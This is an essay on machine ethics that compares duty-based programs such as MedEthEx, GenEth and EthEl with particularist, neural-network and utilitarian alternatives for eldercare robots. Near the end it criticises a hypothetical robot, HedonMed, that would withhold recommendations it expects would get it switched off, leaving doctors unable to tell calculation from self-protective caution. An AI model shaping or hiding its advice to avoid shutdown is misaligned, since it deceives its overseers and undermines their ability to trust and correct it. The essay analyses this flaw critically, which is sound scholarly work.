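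In the same paper, the roboticist Alan Winfield describes the existing machines that reason explicitly about ethics as a handful of laboratory prototypes, built only to test ideas about how to make such machines. He says this partly to defend them, since a prototype has no commercial use that anyone needs to stop. The Andersons repeat there that humans should stay involved where people disagree about the ethics. Zhong and colleagues recommend more work on single domains because a narrow scope makes the problem easier. They think medicine has attracted so much of this research because it already had established principles.

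Testing is the weak point of the whole field. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, lists the objective validation of such systems as an unresolved problem. Zhong and colleagues examined papers that build machines directly from ethical theories and found that nearly half included no evaluation. The Andersons tested GenEth against five ethicists, which is more than many of their colleagues attempted.

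Anderson and Anderson's main reply to the objection that they used too few cases is that the rule was never meant to be final. Anyone can look for a counterexample and refine the rule. For GenEth, they write of "provisional determinations about untested cases".

This is a fair description of how the programs work, and revision does fix individual mistakes, but it can be slow. Suppose an ethicist tells MedEthEx that the wanted treatment is right in the example above. The program must then tighten clause 3, either by raising the minimum for harm from 1 to 2 or by raising the minimum for benefit from -4 to -3. Its preference for restricting few duties favours the change to harm, since clause 3 already restricts that duty. The same contradiction then reappears one point further along, at +2, -4, -2, where another ethicist would have to notice it.

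The larger problem is that a user can't tell which answers are provisional. MedEthEx would recommend trying again with the patient with the bad fortnight just as it recommends accepting the antibiotic refusal, although an ethicist's verdict supports only the second. Before giving advice, a program could check whether the new case is at least as favourable on every duty as some training case, and tell the user if it is not. In MedEthEx this check would flag two of the 18 cases, and the program could put the milder one to an ethicist. If the ethicist said to try again, the same answer would follow for the severe case by dominance. If the ethicist said to accept, the program would need to ask about the severe case as well.

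## Objections to ranking duties from experts' judgments

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, denies that ethicists are the right people to ask about doubtful cases in eldercare. Other philosophers doubt that a general rule can settle conflicts between duties, or that a machine should start from duties at all.

### Who should decide?

Misselhorn considers the Andersons' work the most detailed and promising attempt to give an eldercare system moral capacities, but objects to its reliance on ethicists. Ethicists agree with each other much less than experts in other fields do, and it is unclear what makes someone an expert on moral situations that everybody faces. Misselhorn also holds that a moral decision must be justified in terms of the interests of the people it affects. In eldercare those are the people who need care, their relatives and their carers,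 so designers should ask them which values matter.

Asking people what they want has a known risk, because poverty or other bad circumstances can distort their wishes into what philosophers call adaptive preferences. For example, an old man who feels useless may say that he doesn't deserve treatment. Misselhorn would discuss such answers in interviews and focus groups, and thinks it wrong to let experts decide instead.

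The next objection is that autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence are too few. They don't separate physical health from mental well-being, and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data a robot collects. The Andersons could reply that GenEth was designed to add duties, and their later robot had seven. But none of the seven covers privacy or dignity, even though a robot has to watch a patient for much of the day to notice when he has stopped moving.

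Misselhorn also objects that the rules are rigid, because the program learns from cases but then applies the same rule to every patient, whatever that patient cares about. The objection is only partly fair to MedEthEx, because under clause 1 the program accepts the religious patient's refusal whatever harm follows, so his own values decide the case. It is fully justified for EthEl, which does not collect patients' reasons for refusing.

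The proposed alternative starts with interviews in which old people name the values that matter to them in care. Designers then write scenarios in which those values conflict, such as how often the robot should check on someone who isn't moving, or whether it should constantly record medical data and send them to a hospital. In a training phase, the user chooses between options in such scenarios, and the robot builds a profile of how the user ranks the values. It keeps adjusting the profile as the user comments on its later decisions.

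As an invented example of how a profile would affect the timing of a visit, suppose that checking on a motionless user takes away one point of autonomy, and that the health at stake grows by one point an hour. A user who gives health a weight of 3 and autonomy a weight of 1 gets a visit after 20 minutes, while a user with the opposite weights gets one after three hours. Both get what they asked for, but if the second user has had a stroke, he can't revise his profile while he waits.

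Misselhorn limits the proposal to people who live at home and can still make basic decisions about their lives. This limit is hard to apply in the stroke example, because immobility may be a sign that the user no longer meets these conditions. The proposal also excludes care homes, where the Andersons imagined EthEl working, and driverless cars, because a car affects many people besides its owner. As of 2019, nobody had built the proposed system.

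### The case for ethicists

Anderson and Anderson would avoid moral disagreement by keeping machines out of whatever ethicists still dispute. They reject the view that value judgments are relative to societies or individuals, and they expect agreement about machines to come fairly easily.

This answers part of Misselhorn's objection, because people with incompatible theories can still agree that a car shouldn't hit a pedestrian. But the outside ethicists split evenly on six of the 28 dilemmas in the Ethical Turing Test, so agreement was less common than the Andersons hoped. A robot also can't always stay out of a dispute, because if it declines to decide whether to call a doctor, the doctor isn't called.

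In the interview published by Anderson and colleagues in 2021, Michael Anderson also defends moral expertise. He says that because people make ethical decisions every day, they fail to see that ethics has experts like any other academic subject. He thinks ordinary intuitions are full of partiality and inconsistency, which ethicists can help correct.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested something close to this claim. They gave moral puzzles to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied the order of the puzzles. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person or, in the other version, pushes one person in front of it. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike.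 Order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), the same two researchers found that neither a forced pause for thought nor reported expertise on the issue reduced such effects. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Horvath and Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and lay people for five known biases. They found that some affected the ethicists too, although in some cases the ethicists did slightly better.

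The result about principles matters most for GenEth, because an ethicist enters cases one at a time and watches a principle take shape, so an early case could influence the verdict on a later one. The Andersons could guard against this by giving several ethicists the same cases in different random orders and keeping only the verdicts that don't change. This is close to the agreement Rawls required of competent judges.

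This evidence is limited because the experiments used puzzles chosen to pull people in two directions. The Andersons trained their systems on cases they considered clear, where order probably matters less. The evidence also only partly undermines the Andersons' position, because lay judgments were no steadier, so surveying patients would not provide consistency either.

But Misselhorn's case for asking patients doesn't depend on their being consistent. An ethicist's verdict is useful as evidence about what is right, so it loses value if it varies with the order of the questions. A patient has the right to decide about his own care because it is his life, and he keeps that right if he changes his mind.

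The strongest point in the Andersons' favour is that some decisions affect more people than the one whose preferences the robot has learned. A nurse who gets a message from EthEl every twenty minutes has interests too, and Misselhorn's user profile leaves them out. Susan Leigh Anderson's acceptance of majority opinion on driverless cars is consistent with this point, since everybody on the road is affected by how cars behave. Although neither side proposes it, an eldercare robot could use ethicists' verdicts to set limits on every user's profile, such as a maximum time without a check, and let the user decide within them.

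### What lay people think of a robot that overrides a refusal

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, asked lay people about a harsher version of EthEl's situation, in which a doctor orders a nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force. In four experiments with a total of 2,150 participants, people preferred nurses who disobeyed the order and respected the patient's refusal. They also accepted forced medication less readily from the robot than from the human.

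The researchers then changed the story by describing the nurse as competent or incompetent, having the patient live or die afterwards, and automating the whole chain of command. The pattern persisted in all three cases. An anthropologist had also interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine Finnish care homes, and their worries about nursing robots were mainly about autonomy and trust.

The average lay judgment agrees with the Andersons' rule that a fully autonomous patient's refusal should be respected. But an average can hide a lot of disagreement, so it doesn't establish the consensus that the Andersons require. The difference between how people judge humans and robots is a bigger problem for them, because MedEthEx learned what a doctor should do and EthEl applied the same rule to a robot. If people hold robots to a stricter standard for overriding someone, a verdict about a doctor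 may not apply to a robot.

GenEth would miss this too, because it treats two actions with the same duty levels as morally identical, regardless of who performs them. An ethicist could add a feature for who is acting, but only if they recognized that it might matter.

EthEl never forces anyone to do anything, and its reminders may bother people far less than force would. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's ratings of a care robot depended on whether it repeated its request or gave the medicine by force, and on the patient's condition, which ranged from mild vision problems to acute schizophrenia. Designers could ask patients directly how they would feel about a second reminder or a message to the doctor.

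### Does Ross's theory need a rule?

Even if everybody agreed on the judges, their verdicts might not follow a rule. Anderson and colleagues considered the lack of a decision procedure a defect in Ross's theory, but Ross left it out on purpose. In *The Right and the Good*, he held that people can be certain of general principles, for instance that having made a promise counts in favour of keeping it, but not of which act is their duty in a particular situation.

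Ross's reason is that a principle concerns one aspect of an act, while the final verdict concerns the whole act, including everything good and bad about it. He compared reaching this verdict to judging a poem's beauty. A critic can list the poem's merits and faults but doesn't deduce an overall opinion from the list. Our sense of our duty in a particular case, Ross wrote, is "highly fallible, but it is the only guide we have to our duty".

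Within its one dilemma, MedEthEx does what Ross thought the critic couldn't do, since anyone who knows the duty levels can deduce the verdict. That counts against the strongest version of Ross's view, on which no rule can determine how stringent one duty is compared with another. But Ross ranked some duties in general terms, and could have accepted the four clauses as a summary of past judgments about refusals. He would have denied that they settle the next case before anyone has looked at it.

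The doctor also still has to decide whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which is the kind of overall judgment that Ross described, made one step earlier.

### Can the same feature count both ways?

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends moral particularism, the view that a feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. Ross, by contrast, held that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else outweighs it. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy imagines borrowing a book and then learning that the lender stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but here, Dancy says, it is no reason at all.

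In a critical discussion, *A particularistic moral mind*, Marrone (2021) summarises particularism as denying both that there are general moral principles and that moral people are people who have them. Dancy is not a relativist and thinks moral questions have right answers. He also allows that a feature may count for or against an action by default, though other features of the situation can cancel or reverse this.

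GenEth doesn't allow reversals. Its clauses only set minimum differentials, so doing better on a duty can never make a clause fail. Pleasure is a good test of this assumption, because most people count it in an act's favour, but many think a cruel act is worse if the person doing it enjoys it. The three comparisons below use two duties, to maximise pleasure and to minimise cruelty.

| Case | Better option | Pleasure | Cruelty |
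|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A carer can play music that a resident loves, or not | Play it | +2 | 0 |
| 2. A carer would enjoy humiliating a resident | Don't | -2 | +2 |
| 3. A carer humiliates a resident, with or without enjoying it | Without | -2 | 0 |

GenEth can learn a principle from cases 1 and 2, because the duty to minimise cruelty outweighs the pleasure. That principle cannot also cover case 3, whose differentials are exactly those of case 1 reversed, and no other set of clauses can cover both cases. GenEth would report the contradiction, and the ethicist would look for a missing feature. The obvious repair is to replace pleasure with two features, innocent pleasure and pleasure in someone's suffering, and to maximise the first and minimise the second.

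Whenever a feature seems to change direction, the ethicist can split it, so GenEth's success on a set of cases can't refute Dancy. A defender of principles would say that the new features are what mattered all along, while a particularist would expect the splitting never to end and predict that innocent pleasure will need dividing too. Who is right depends on how many features it takes before new cases stop causing contradictions. The Andersons could have measured this by counting the features as they added cases, but six driving cases are too few to show a trend.

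MedEthEx provides even less of a test, because its definitions fixed the directions before the program was given any verdicts. Ethicists could still have disagreed with those directions. Only 175 of the 262,144 possible sets of verdicts on the 18 cases fit them, so if independent verdicts on all 18 matched the published table, that would be real evidence that the directions hold for refusals. But the program learned from verdicts on only four of the cases.

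That evidence would still do little to weaken Dancy's position, because he accepts default directions and there may be nothing in this narrow dilemma that reverses them. The nine fully autonomous refusals also fit both views equally well, since the verdict is the same however much harm is at stake. Ross would say that the harm still counts against accepting the refusal but that autonomy outweighs it, while Dancy could say that a fully autonomous refusal cancels the reason to prevent the harm.

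### A neural network for moral cases

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini explored this idea with a small network that classifies acts as permissible or impermissible. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. The case descriptions also include motives and consequences, such as revenge, self-defence or saving many innocent people. The network processes each description one phrase at a time, and a set of context units stores a copy of its earlier processing. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

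The network learned to classify killing someone to escape an imposed burden as wrong, and letting someone die for the same reason as permissible. It gave these answers in all 33 test cases of each kind. The distinction comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 article on abortion, in which a kidnapped person wakes up connected to a sick violinist who will die if the two are separated.

Guarini tested how killing and freedom from a burden each affected the network's output by giving it cases it had never seen. The network classified killing as impermissible when no motive or consequence was stated. It classified an act that brought freedom from a burden as permissible when a meaningless phrase replaced the verb. This suggests that killing counts against an act, that freedom from a burden counts for it, and that killing outweighs this freedom when both are present.

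Guarini also examined the network's middle layer, whose 24 units represent each case as a point in 24-dimensional space. A case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network finally classified it as impermissible. Guarini's explanation is that the two features keep their directions throughout the network, while their relative strength changes between the middle layer and the output. On this reading, the network follows what Guarini calls contributory standards, in which a feature's direction is fixed but the size of its contribution can vary.

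The Andersons' clauses are contributory standards in much the same sense. Preventing some harm decides against accepting a refusal when its autonomy is doubtful and makes no difference when it is fully autonomous, but never favours accepting it. The network tests the assumption better, because its middle layer lets it learn a feature that counts for an action in some cases and against it in others, which a set of minimum differentials cannot represent. The network apparently didn't learn such a feature here.

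Guarini supplied the network's labels, and if they treat killing as always counting against an act, a network that fits them will probably do the same. Including cases with Dancy's kind of reversal would have made the test harder. How the middle layer is interpreted also depends on how distance between cases is measured, and Guarini accepts that another measure might give different results.

Guarini's philosophical argument is stronger than the network evidence. If no feature had a direction (counting for or against an act) outside its particular context, nothing learned from one case would apply to another, and a person would need to store every verdict separately. People do judge new cases, so something about how features counted in old cases must carry over. Dancy's default directions are an attempt to answer this argument.

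A set of cave examples supports Ross's description over the idea that reasons can be cancelled. A large man is stuck in the only exit, and everyone inside will die unless he moves. To get out, the others have to kill him in one version, wound him badly in another, and only ask him to make an effort in a third. Many people would permit all three, but killing seems morally much closer to wounding than to asking. If saving so many lives cancelled the reason against killing, the three acts should seem alike. Guarini concludes that the reason against killing still counts, even though saving the lives outweighs it. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises a related doubt about whether Dancy's view can explain why similarity between cases comes in degrees.

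We could run the same test on refusals. Suppose a doctor accepts the religious patient's refusal of the antibiotic and then learns of a treatment that his religion allows. Almost everyone would say that she should offer it, which suggests that the harm still mattered even when she accepted his refusal.

### Should a machine start from duties?

Ross, Dancy and the Andersons all treat considered judgments about cases as their starting evidence. In Philosophy Now, the Andersons argue that theories which look only at consequences can conflict with justice, because what people deserve depends on what they have done. They also argue that Kant's theory can ignore consequences. They prefer Ross's approach partly because it allows for "needed exceptions" to each duty.

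Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, reply that this argument begs the question. An exception is needed only if making it is right, and the rival theories disagree about which exceptions are right. Moral theories should therefore be used to examine the exceptions people ordinarily make, and permitting those exceptions does not by itself count in a theory's favor.

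In the antibiotic case, for example, the Andersons' program assumes that the doctor should accept the religious patient's refusal, and any theory that disagrees fails the Andersons' test of agreement with intuition. A utilitarian would first ask whether accepting the refusal leaves people better off. Rawls's procedure allows that challenge but the Andersons' version doesn't, so the objection applies more to their method than to Ross's theory.

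The charge also applies in part to the critics. Their preprint, *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, agrees that a moral theory should begin with considered judgments, but assumes from the start that happiness is the only good thing. Somebody who thinks a promise matters in itself has no reason to accept this.

Their own theory is satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, which calls for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. The preprint describes an imaginary robot, HedonMed, that follows this theory, and draws on R. M. Hare's distinction between two levels of moral thinking. When time or information is short, HedonMed uses rules of thumb such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes", which resemble prima facie duties. Otherwise it calculates the consequences and drops any rule that conflicts with the result. It values autonomy as a large part of a patient's welfare,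 but overrides it in the rare cases where welfare requires this.

Lucas and Comstock report that their theory reaches the same verdict as the duty-based one in the Andersons' eldercare case. But their preprint describes EthEl as adding up each action's levels and choosing the higher total, which the learned rule doesn't do. In the antibiotic case, adding up the levels gives +3 for trying again and -2 for accepting, so the doctor would try again to change the religious patient's mind. The preprint also gives waiting a level of 2 on autonomy and reminding a level of -1, and under the learned rule a robot with those levels would never remind anyone. The two theories agree partly because the preprint describes EthEl as something close to a utilitarian.

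It also gets Ross wrong in calling his duties overriding and absolute, which is the opposite of prima facie.

The satisficing part of the theory needs more work. According to the preprint, a decision is good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. If this were a requirement, it would rule out killing one person to save five, and the Andersons' main objection to utilitarianism was that it can allow such killings. But the preprint also says that a doctor should let Paul put up with a small pain if Peter will otherwise die for lack of the same medicine, which leaves Paul worse off. By its last sentence, the preprint has made producing the greatest good the machine's only duty, which is maximising rather than satisficing.

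HedonMed's advice may also be dishonest. If it predicts that people will find a recommendation so inhumane that they will switch it off, it has a decisive reason not to make that recommendation. Lucas and Comstock want the robot to stay acceptable to doctors while it slowly persuades them, but in the meantime the doctors wouldn't know which of its answers came from the calculation and which from caution. A learned principle gives a system no such reason to withhold a recommendation.

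The Andersons' programs don't exclude utilitarianism. In the interview by Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson says that a utilitarian might regard net good as the only ethically relevant feature, but that he prefers a finer list because it helps to explain decisions. An ethicist who agreed with the utilitarian could give GenEth one duty, to maximise net good, and it would learn a single clause. GenEth couldn't learn satisficing utilitarianism, which accepts any action that does enough good. If a level of 0 is enough, actions at levels 2 and 1 are both acceptable, but of actions at levels 0 and -1 only the first is. GenEth keeps only the differential, which is 1 in both comparisons, so it can't distinguish them.

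The choice of starting point would affect how a robot treats promises. The Andersons' later robot keeps its commitment to remind a patient however small the benefit. HedonMed would skip the reminder whenever it could do more good elsewhere, after allowing for the patient's loss of trust. That seems worse for a patient who relies on being reminded. But if another patient has lain motionless for an hour when the reminder is due, HedonMed would go to her at once, whereas the learned principle does not settle this conflict.
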